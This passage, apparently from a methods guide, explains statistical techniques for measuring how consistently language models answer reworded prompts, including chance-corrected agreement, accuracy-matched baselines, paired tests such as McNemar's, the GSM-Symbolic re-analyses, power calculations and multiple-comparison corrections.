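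Coin flipping is usually too low a baseline for a robustness score. In the results of Alali and colleagues, Mistral-7B took the same side under all three paraphrases on 13 of 24 political issues. A coin-flipper would be consistent on at least that many in only 0.2% of tests. But a responder that ignored the question and randomly chose one answer label 80% of the time and the other 20% would be consistent on 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of issues, or about 12.5 of the 24. The tester should therefore compare the model with a random responder that uses each answer as often as the model does.

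Each robustness score also has its own chance level. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models five paraphrases of each of 200 opinion questions, to be answered "yes", "no" or "neither". Their consistency rate is the share of paraphrases that receive the majority answer, and the best model, DeepSeek Reasoner, reached about 91%. A model that chose between "yes" and "no" at random with equal probability would average 69%, because at least three of its five answers would always match.

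### Chance-corrected agreement

Cohen's kappa builds the random responder into the score. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, given how often each answer occurs:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If a model says "yes" to 90% of questions in both the original and reworded versions, chance alone would produce an agreement of 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so an observed agreement of 88% gives a kappa of only 0.33. If another model says "yes" half the time in both versions, chance would produce 50%, and an observed agreement of 83% gives a kappa of 0.66. The second model's answers match less often, but their agreement is better evidence of how the model responds to the questions.

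Alhetelah and Ahmad found high consistency rates for all five models they tested, but the kappa between original and paraphrased questions was 0.64 to 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner, and only about 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These last two models also gave the same answer as each other on 92.9% of prompts, which would be expected if both answered "yes" to nearly everything. A confidence interval for kappa should be computed by resampling whole questions.

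Kappa's weakness is that it depends on the mix of statements. In the running example, two responses to the same statement agree 77.6% of the time. If the model's recorded position is "agree" on every statement, chance agreement is 68% and kappa is 0.30, the same as the intraclass correlation. If the recorded positions are half "agree" and half "disagree", chance agreement is 50% and kappa rises to 0.55, even though the model is equally steady in both cases. A low kappa may mean only that most statements get the same answer, and kappa is undefined (0/0) for a model that always gives one answer. It is best to report kappa with the raw agreement and the share of each answer.

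### Reversed statements

A model that always answers "agree" scores 100% on strict consistency, no matter how many paraphrases are tested. Adding a reversed statement reveals the problem, because a model that agrees that the city should keep rent control should disagree that the city should abolish it. If one of the five wordings is reversed and must receive the opposite answer, the score of the model that always agrees falls from 100% to 0%, while the score of a model that answers by coin flip stays at 6.25%.

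Ceron and colleagues included such reversals in their political test, and personality questionnaires have long used them. The 44-item questionnaire that Tosato and colleagues gave their models includes reverse-coded items to control for people's tendency to agree with whatever they read.

The problem also affects tests that compare probabilities instead of reading answers. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, examined how strongly models associate groups with stereotyped attributes. The basic measure is the log-probability of the attribute after one group minus its log-probability after another. For "good at math", the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.33 for boys compared with girls, which seems to favour girls. But it also scored −0.48 for "bad at math", so both phrases were more likely after "girls". Subtracting the second score from the first leaves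 +0.15, a weak association of boys with being good at math. For 17% to 30% of the stereotypes, models gave both an attribute and its opposite a higher probability after the same group.

A model can fail on a reversed statement for other reasons. Language models sometimes misread negation, so Stepanova and colleagues looked for opposite attributes instead of inserting "not" wherever they could. A respondent can also reasonably reject both "taxes should rise" and "taxes should fall". Reversals are therefore fairest when exactly one of the two statements can be right and the people who check them agree on that.

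### The accuracy-matched baseline

A model that gets nearly everything right will also be consistent, because right answers to the same question match. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this with a baseline matched to accuracy. They tested nine freely downloadable models on 100 examples from each of six datasets. They ran each example once under each of 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of added noise and two temperatures.

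Their baseline is the probability of answering consistently under all 24 configurations if every answer is an independent draw with the model's overall accuracy, *a*. For high accuracy this is approximately

baseline = *a*²⁴.

On IMDB, the models classified film reviews as positive or negative with 95% to 97% accuracy. Their consistency ranged from 81% to 94%, while the baseline ranged from 33% to 54%. Below an accuracy of 80%, the baseline is practically zero. Across all models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness emerges once a model masters a task, and that it is well above what a high success rate would produce by chance.

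The correlation is real, but the comparison with the baseline is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula assumes that every question is equally hard for the model. Suppose a model is always right on 95% of questions and has a one-in-five chance of being right on the other 5% each time it answers. Its accuracy is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 96%, so the baseline is 0.96²⁴ = 38%. Its actual consistency is about 95%, which beats the baseline by 57 points even though its answers to the hard questions are entirely unstable.

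This happens whenever difficulty is uneven. A rate raised to the 24th power grows increasingly fast as the rate rises, so the average of the powers is always larger than the power of the average. The running example has a smaller gap of the same kind, since its strict consistency is 54% and the accuracy-matched baseline is 33%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found similar unevenness in their own data on the easier datasets, where results for most questions varied little or not at all between configurations and results for a minority varied a lot.

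A good reason to call the 95% high is that robustness means being right under all 24 configurations, but this reason doesn't need the baseline. The baseline also can't show whether wording matters. Another model could always be right on 90% of questions and, on the rest, always be right under the same 14 configurations and always wrong under the other ten. Its accuracy would also be about 96% and its consistency would be 90%, far above a baseline of 36%, yet all of its inconsistencies would come from the configuration. Running the unchanged prompt 24 times would separate the two models, because the first would again be consistent on 95% of questions and the second on 100%.

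The baseline is also sensitive to errors in the accuracy estimate. Near 96%, a one-point increase in accuracy raises the baseline by about 10 points. This matters little for a claim about the 100 reviews tested, because 2,400 answers give a precise estimate of accuracy on those reviews. But for a claim about film reviews in general, the 95% Wilson interval for 96 out of 100 runs from 90% to 98%, which gives a baseline anywhere from 8% to 68%.

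Accuracy is more useful for choosing which models to compare. On the same yes-or-no reading questions from BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but their consistency was 78% and 56%. The Wilson intervals, 69% to 85% and 46% to 65%, do not overlap. Such a small difference in average accuracy can't explain the gap in consistency.

High consistency can also accompany very low accuracy. ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, has a robustness score that falls as the range of a model's scores on each question grows. A model that fails a question every time has a range of zero on it. In the published results for ToRR's financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score of 14 models, 0.63, with an accuracy of 4%.

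### Comparing models with people

People don't answer surveys with perfect consistency, so a human baseline can show whether it is reasonable to expect 100% consistency from a model. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses a dataset in which people answered 68 questions twice. Their first answers predicted their second with an average accuracy of 0.82. A language model predicted people's answers with an accuracy of 0.76, and it tended to do worse on questions where people were inconsistent, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The suggested reason is that some questions are ambiguous. A tester with such data can check whether the model is inconsistent on the same questions as people. If it is, the wording of the test may be at fault.

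Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared models with people more directly. They ran the same 30 employee profiles through each model 20 times and calculated the intraclass correlation between runs. Across 31 models, the correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87, and 23 models matched or exceeded a published human figure of 0.78. With only 30 profiles, a correlation of 0.87 has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.80 to 0.93, so the study can't reliably show whether models close to 0.78 score above or below people.

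The comparison also favours the models. People who retake a questionnaire may have changed jobs, moods or opinions in the meantime, whereas the model receives the same profile and prompt seconds or days later. People may remember their earlier answers, though, which would favour them. An intraclass correlation also depends on how much the respondents differ from each other. If the variance within respondents is 0.25, the correlation is 0.80 when the variance between respondents is 1, but 0.50 when it is 0.25. A model given very different profiles can therefore look more reliable than a group of similar colleagues.

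When a test rewords prompts, people's answers are most useful for checking whether the meaning stayed the same. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small edits that changed the meaning of 30 short moral scenarios. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard, and the edit changed "to shame him" to "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Across the scenarios, ratings shifted by 2.20 points on average for people and by 0.42 to 1.25 for the models. The models would therefore get higher robustness scores than the people, even though the people were right to change their answers when the meaning changed.

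Human norms can also mislead. Tosato and colleagues plot average human personality scores and their standard deviations next to the models' results. Those standard deviations measure how much people differ from one another, not how much one person's answers change. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 on five-point items, and the norms can't show whether one person's answers would vary less.

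A fair comparison would give people and models the same wordings and answer options, after independent readers had confirmed that rewording left the meaning unchanged. Each group would answer the original twice, to provide its own repeat baseline, and a reworded version once. The tester would then use the same measure for both groups to compare how much more their answers changed with rewording than with repetition. Shuffling the questions and leaving time between sessions would make it harder for people to repeat answers from memory. For the reason Clark gave, the human figure needs a standard error that accounts for variation among both the people and the statements.

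## How should a drop in score or a gap between two models be tested?

Whether the test is for a drop from original to reworded prompts or a gap between two models, each statement has two averages to compare. The tester should subtract one from the other for each statement, then compute the standard error of those differences. Some statements are hard under every wording or for every model, and the subtraction cancels this shared difficulty. It would stay in the standard error if the tester compared only the two overall scores.

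### A gap between two models

If *d*ᵢ is model A's average on statement *i* minus model B's, then over *n* statements

standard error of the gap = standard deviation of the *d*ᵢ / √*n*.

Miller gives an equivalent formula that uses the standard errors of the two scores and *r*, the correlation between the models' statement averages:

SE(gap) = √(SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2*r* × SE(A) × SE(B)).

Suppose model A, from the running example, scores 0.80 and model B scores 0.73 on the same 40 statements. Both standard errors are 0.036, and the correlation is 0.6.

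| Calculation | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the 7-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| unpaired (*r* set to 0) | 0.051 | −3 to 17 points |
| paired (*r* = 0.6) | 0.032 | 0.5 to 13.5 points |

The unpaired interval includes zero and the paired one does not, although both use the same responses. The unpaired calculation is correct only if the models were given different statements.

Separate error bars for each model would hide the gap on a chart. The 95% intervals are 0.727 to 0.873 and 0.657 to 0.803, so each contains the other model's score. The bars would stop overlapping only if the gap exceeded 14.6 points, more than twice the 6.5 points that the paired calculation requires.

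Pairing makes no difference to a claim about only these 40 statements, because the standard error then includes only response noise, which is independent between the models. With shared templates, the gap can also vary by template, so the tester should apply the formula for crossed data to the differences.

### A drop from the original wording

In the running example, each statement has five responses to its original wording and 20 to its four rewordings. If wording has no effect, the variation between statements cancels completely, and the standard error of the drop is

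√((0.112/5 + 0.112/20) / 40) = 0.026.

An unpaired calculation would give 0.056. If wordings have a variance of 0.02, as in the earlier version of the example, the paired figure rises to 0.035. Most of the noise in the drop comes from the five responses to the original wording, so a tester who mainly wants to measure a drop should collect about as many responses to it as to all the rewordings combined. That would reduce the 0.026 to 0.021.

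With one binary grade per prompt, a statement's grade can only get worse, get better or stay the same after rewording. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a study of variations in maths questions, labels these outcomes "broke", "fixed" and "stayed". McNemar's test uses only the statements whose grade changed. If rewording does no net harm, each of these is equally likely to have broken or been fixed.

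Suppose rewording breaks 30 of 400 statements and fixes 14, a net drop of 4 points. The p-value is about 2%, the chance that 44 flips of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly. If rewording broke 58 and fixed 42, the drop would still be 4 points, but the p-value would be 13%, because the same drop is harder to detect when more grades change.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used this test to check whether compressing a model reduces its accuracy. They calculate that if accuracy is near 50% and the two models' grades differ on 10% of questions, treating the scores as independent would make the standard error of the difference about 2.2 times too large. They detected a drop of 0.3 points in one compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B using roughly 20,000 questions.

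Two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B changed the grades on 8.7% and 9.0% of questions, but accuracy was practically unchanged in one and fell by 0.8 points in the other. Even an exact rerun of the uncompressed model changed 1.3% of grades.

Kübler and colleagues test only for a decline, which halves the p-value when the score has fallen. A robustness test should usually be two-sided, since rewording can also raise scores, as it did for Llama 3.1 70B in Brittlebench.

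McNemar's test requires independent pairs. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) applies it to 500 pairs of runs per model, five from each of 100 tasks. The paper warns that pairs from the same task are not independent, so it also reports how many tasks improved and how many got worse. Paraphrases of one statement are not independent either, and the solution is again to average the differences within each statement.

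The averaged differences are no longer binary. For graded scores on 53 puzzles, *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. That test ranks the differences by size, so its result may not match the average drop. A permutation test can use the average directly. It randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each statement's difference, repeats this many times, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

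### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of test can matter. The researchers took 100 school maths questions from GSM8K and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Most of the 25 models scored lower on the variants. The researchers compared each model's 50 variant scores with its original score in a one-sample *t*-test, and the difference was significant for the great majority of models.

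That test treats the original score as exact, even though it comes from only 100 answers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-ran 20 of the models. Phi-3-mini scored 80.0% on the original questions and averaged 78.7% on the variants, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points across the 50 variant sets. The *t*-test divides 2.9 by √50 to get a standard error of 0.4, so the 1.3-point drop would count as significant. But the original score comes from a single set of 100 questions, and the score on a single set typically differs from the average by about 2.9 points, which is more than the drop.

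Ivanova and colleagues had only the published totals for their re-analysis, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). Using unpaired tests, they found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did better. Długosz and colleagues had results for every question, so they could group each original question with its variants, fit a mixed model with an offset for each group, and resample whole groups. They found a significant drop in eight of 20 models.

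Their conclusion that the drop is much less common than the original study implied is too strong, because a non-significant result does not show that there was no drop, and 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants. Their p-values imply a standard error of roughly 3.5 points for a typical model, so the analysis would miss a true drop of 7 points about half the time.

Combining the models gives more information, but they are not independent. The ICLR Blogposts analysis therefore selected seven models, at most one per family. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. But even models from different families answered the same 100 original questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised all their scores. Both kinds of dependence would be accounted for by averaging the drop over models for each question, then computing the standard error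 over the 100 questions.

Statistical significance also doesn't show what caused a drop. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. After they adjusted for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models, so harder arithmetic may explain some of the apparent fragility.

### Does one model lose more than the other?

To test whether rewording hurts model B more than model A, the tester needs a difference of differences. For each statement, this is

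(B's original average − B's reworded average) − (A's original average − A's reworded average).

The standard error is again the standard deviation of these values divided by √*n*.

Suppose model A loses 2 points and model B loses 8, each drop has a standard error of 0.035, and the correlation between the drops is 0.3.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A's drop | 2 points | −5 to 9 |
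| B's drop | 8 points | 1 to 15 |
| B's drop minus A's drop | 6 points | −2 to 14 |

The direct test does not show that B is less robust than A. Comparing the two p-values would suggest that it is, because only B's drop is significant.

Matching is easy to lose in such comparisons. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* uses a chi-squared test to compare the robustness of three solution methods on the same 1,000 problems, but acknowledges that the test assumes independent groups. One way to keep the problems matched would be to score each problem for each method as 1 if the answer went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right and 0 if its correctness didn't change, then subtract one method's score from another's on each problem.

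The answer can also depend on the scale used to measure the change. A fall from 90% to 80% and a fall from 50% to 40% are both 10 points, but the first doubles the failure rate and the second raises it by a fifth. In log-odds, the first fall is twice as large. The tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

### Response noise in paired comparisons

Wang measured the noise in paired comparisons across many tests of correctness. For every pair of models, the all-pairs method computes the variance of their difference on each question and splits it into response noise and variation between questions.

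With one response per question, the total standard error of a gap has turned out to be roughly that of a single model's score, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 in Miller's formula. Readers can use this to check published results quickly. For example, on 500 questions with scores near 70%, a gap below about 4 points could easily be chance.

Response noise was usually larger than question noise in these comparisons, because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models. The standard error from response noise was about twice that from question noise on the maths problems of MATH500, and about six times on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified for two models trained from the same starting point.

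Averaging repeated responses therefore helps most when combined with pairing. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models near 50% accuracy:

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for *p* < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| unpaired, one response | 6% | 12% |
| unpaired, averaged responses | 4% | 8% |
| paired, one response | 4% | 8% |
| paired, averaged responses | 1–2% | 2–4% |

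In the running example, increasing the number of responses per statement from one to 25 reduces the standard error of A's score from 0.063 to 0.036, and that of the gap between A and B from 0.086 to 0.032. A tester therefore has more reason to collect repeated responses when comparing models than when scoring one.

At low randomness settings, however, question noise can be the larger part of the noise, as in Wang's CRUXEval results. The data also come only from tests with right answers, so they may not apply to tests of political opinions. A very precise comparison can also make a trivial gap statistically significant. In one of Wang's examples, a model that has a 61% chance of answering each question correctly is reliably better than one with a 60% chance, given enough responses.

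Wang also warns against measuring every model's error bar against one reference model. Suppose two similar models, B and C, have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.3 with the reference. If every score has a standard error of 3.6 points, the standard error is 4.3 points for the gap between B and the reference but only 1.6 points for the gap between B and C. Error bars measured against the reference would therefore hide a real 4-point gap between B and C.

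Wang found "almost no such surprises" in the total noise on real tests, so one error bar can work for all pairs of models when each question has one response. The finding gives less support for a shared error bar in a robustness test with many responses per statement. Averaging those responses removes most of the response noise, so the standard error depends more on how similar the two models are. The tester should then compute it for each pair.

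### How many statements are needed?

Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, Miller's formula gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²(A)/*K*(A) + σ²(B)/*K*(B)) / δ².

Here δ is the gap to detect, ω² is the variance of the true differences between statements, σ² is the variance of a model's response noise, and *K* is its number of responses per statement. A pilot can be used to estimate the variances. For models A and B with 25 responses per statement, the sum in brackets is 0.042, so detecting a 7-point gap requires 68 statements.

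With only 40 statements, the test would detect a true 7-point gap a little under 60% of the time. The estimates that reached significance would average about 9 points, which is too high, because only the larger estimates reach significance.

| Responses per statement | Standard error of the gap, 40 statements | Gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.086 | 24 points |
| 5 | 0.046 | 13 points |
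| 25 | 0.032 | 9 points |
| unlimited | 0.028 | 8 points |

The same formula works for a drop if the variance of the drops replaces the sum in brackets. In the version of the running example where wordings matter, that variance is 0.048. Detecting a 5-point drop then takes about 150 statements, a 3-point drop about 420, and a 1-point drop almost 3,800.

In an example, Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap, but the calculation contains an arithmetic error. Miller assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Under those assumptions, ω² is 1/12, not the 1/9 Miller uses, and the test needs only 727 questions. The figure of 969 would be right if the correlation were one third.

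With binary grades and one response per prompt, the share of grades that change replaces the sum in brackets. Detecting a 3-point drop takes about 870 statements if rewording changes 10% of grades, and about 1,740 if rewording changes 20%.

Questions whose grades never change add nothing to this test, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing them in advance. They ran one model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and found 5,604 whose grade never changed. The remaining questions included about 86% of the grade changes caused by one kind of compression. The shortened benchmark can still show whether there is a drop, but it exaggerates the size of the drop and makes the model look less consistent than it is.

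### Testing many models or wordings

If a tester runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection but detects more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It remains valid when the tests are correlated, as they are when models are tested on the same statements.

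In the re-analysis by Długosz and colleagues, phi-2 fell from 60.0% to 39.7%, with a p-value below 0.001, which is under the first threshold of 0.0025. The next smallest p-value was 0.013, for Phi-3.5-mini. This was above the second threshold of 0.0026, so the procedure stopped there, and only one of the eight drops that were significant before correction remained significant.

When correcting for multiple comparisons, the tester has to decide which tests to group together. *IRTIQA* (2026), which evaluates AI agents in English, Urdu and a mixture of the two, corrects across the three language comparisons separately for each combination of system, dataset and measure. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* corrects across all 18 tests on its six models. The broader correction is appropriate if the paper will highlight whichever result turns out significant. A single comparison chosen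 in advance needs no correction.

When the same statements are reworded in several ways, Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions, can replace many separate tests with one. To test whether the worst wording is really worse than the original, a tester can shuffle the wording labels within each statement thousands of times and record the largest drop each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose largest drop is at least as large as the observed one. This accounts for the tester having picked the worst wording after seeing the results.

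Ten models form 45 pairs, and readers usually want a ranking. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compare each model with all the others in paired *t*-tests, apply Holm's method, and count the significant results. If two of the other nine models are significantly better than a given model and three are significantly worse, that model ranks between third and seventh.

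In their simulations, when some models were tied, these intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with 66% for bootstrap intervals. The guarantee applies only to a model chosen in advance, so it does not cover one the tester singles out because it ranked first.
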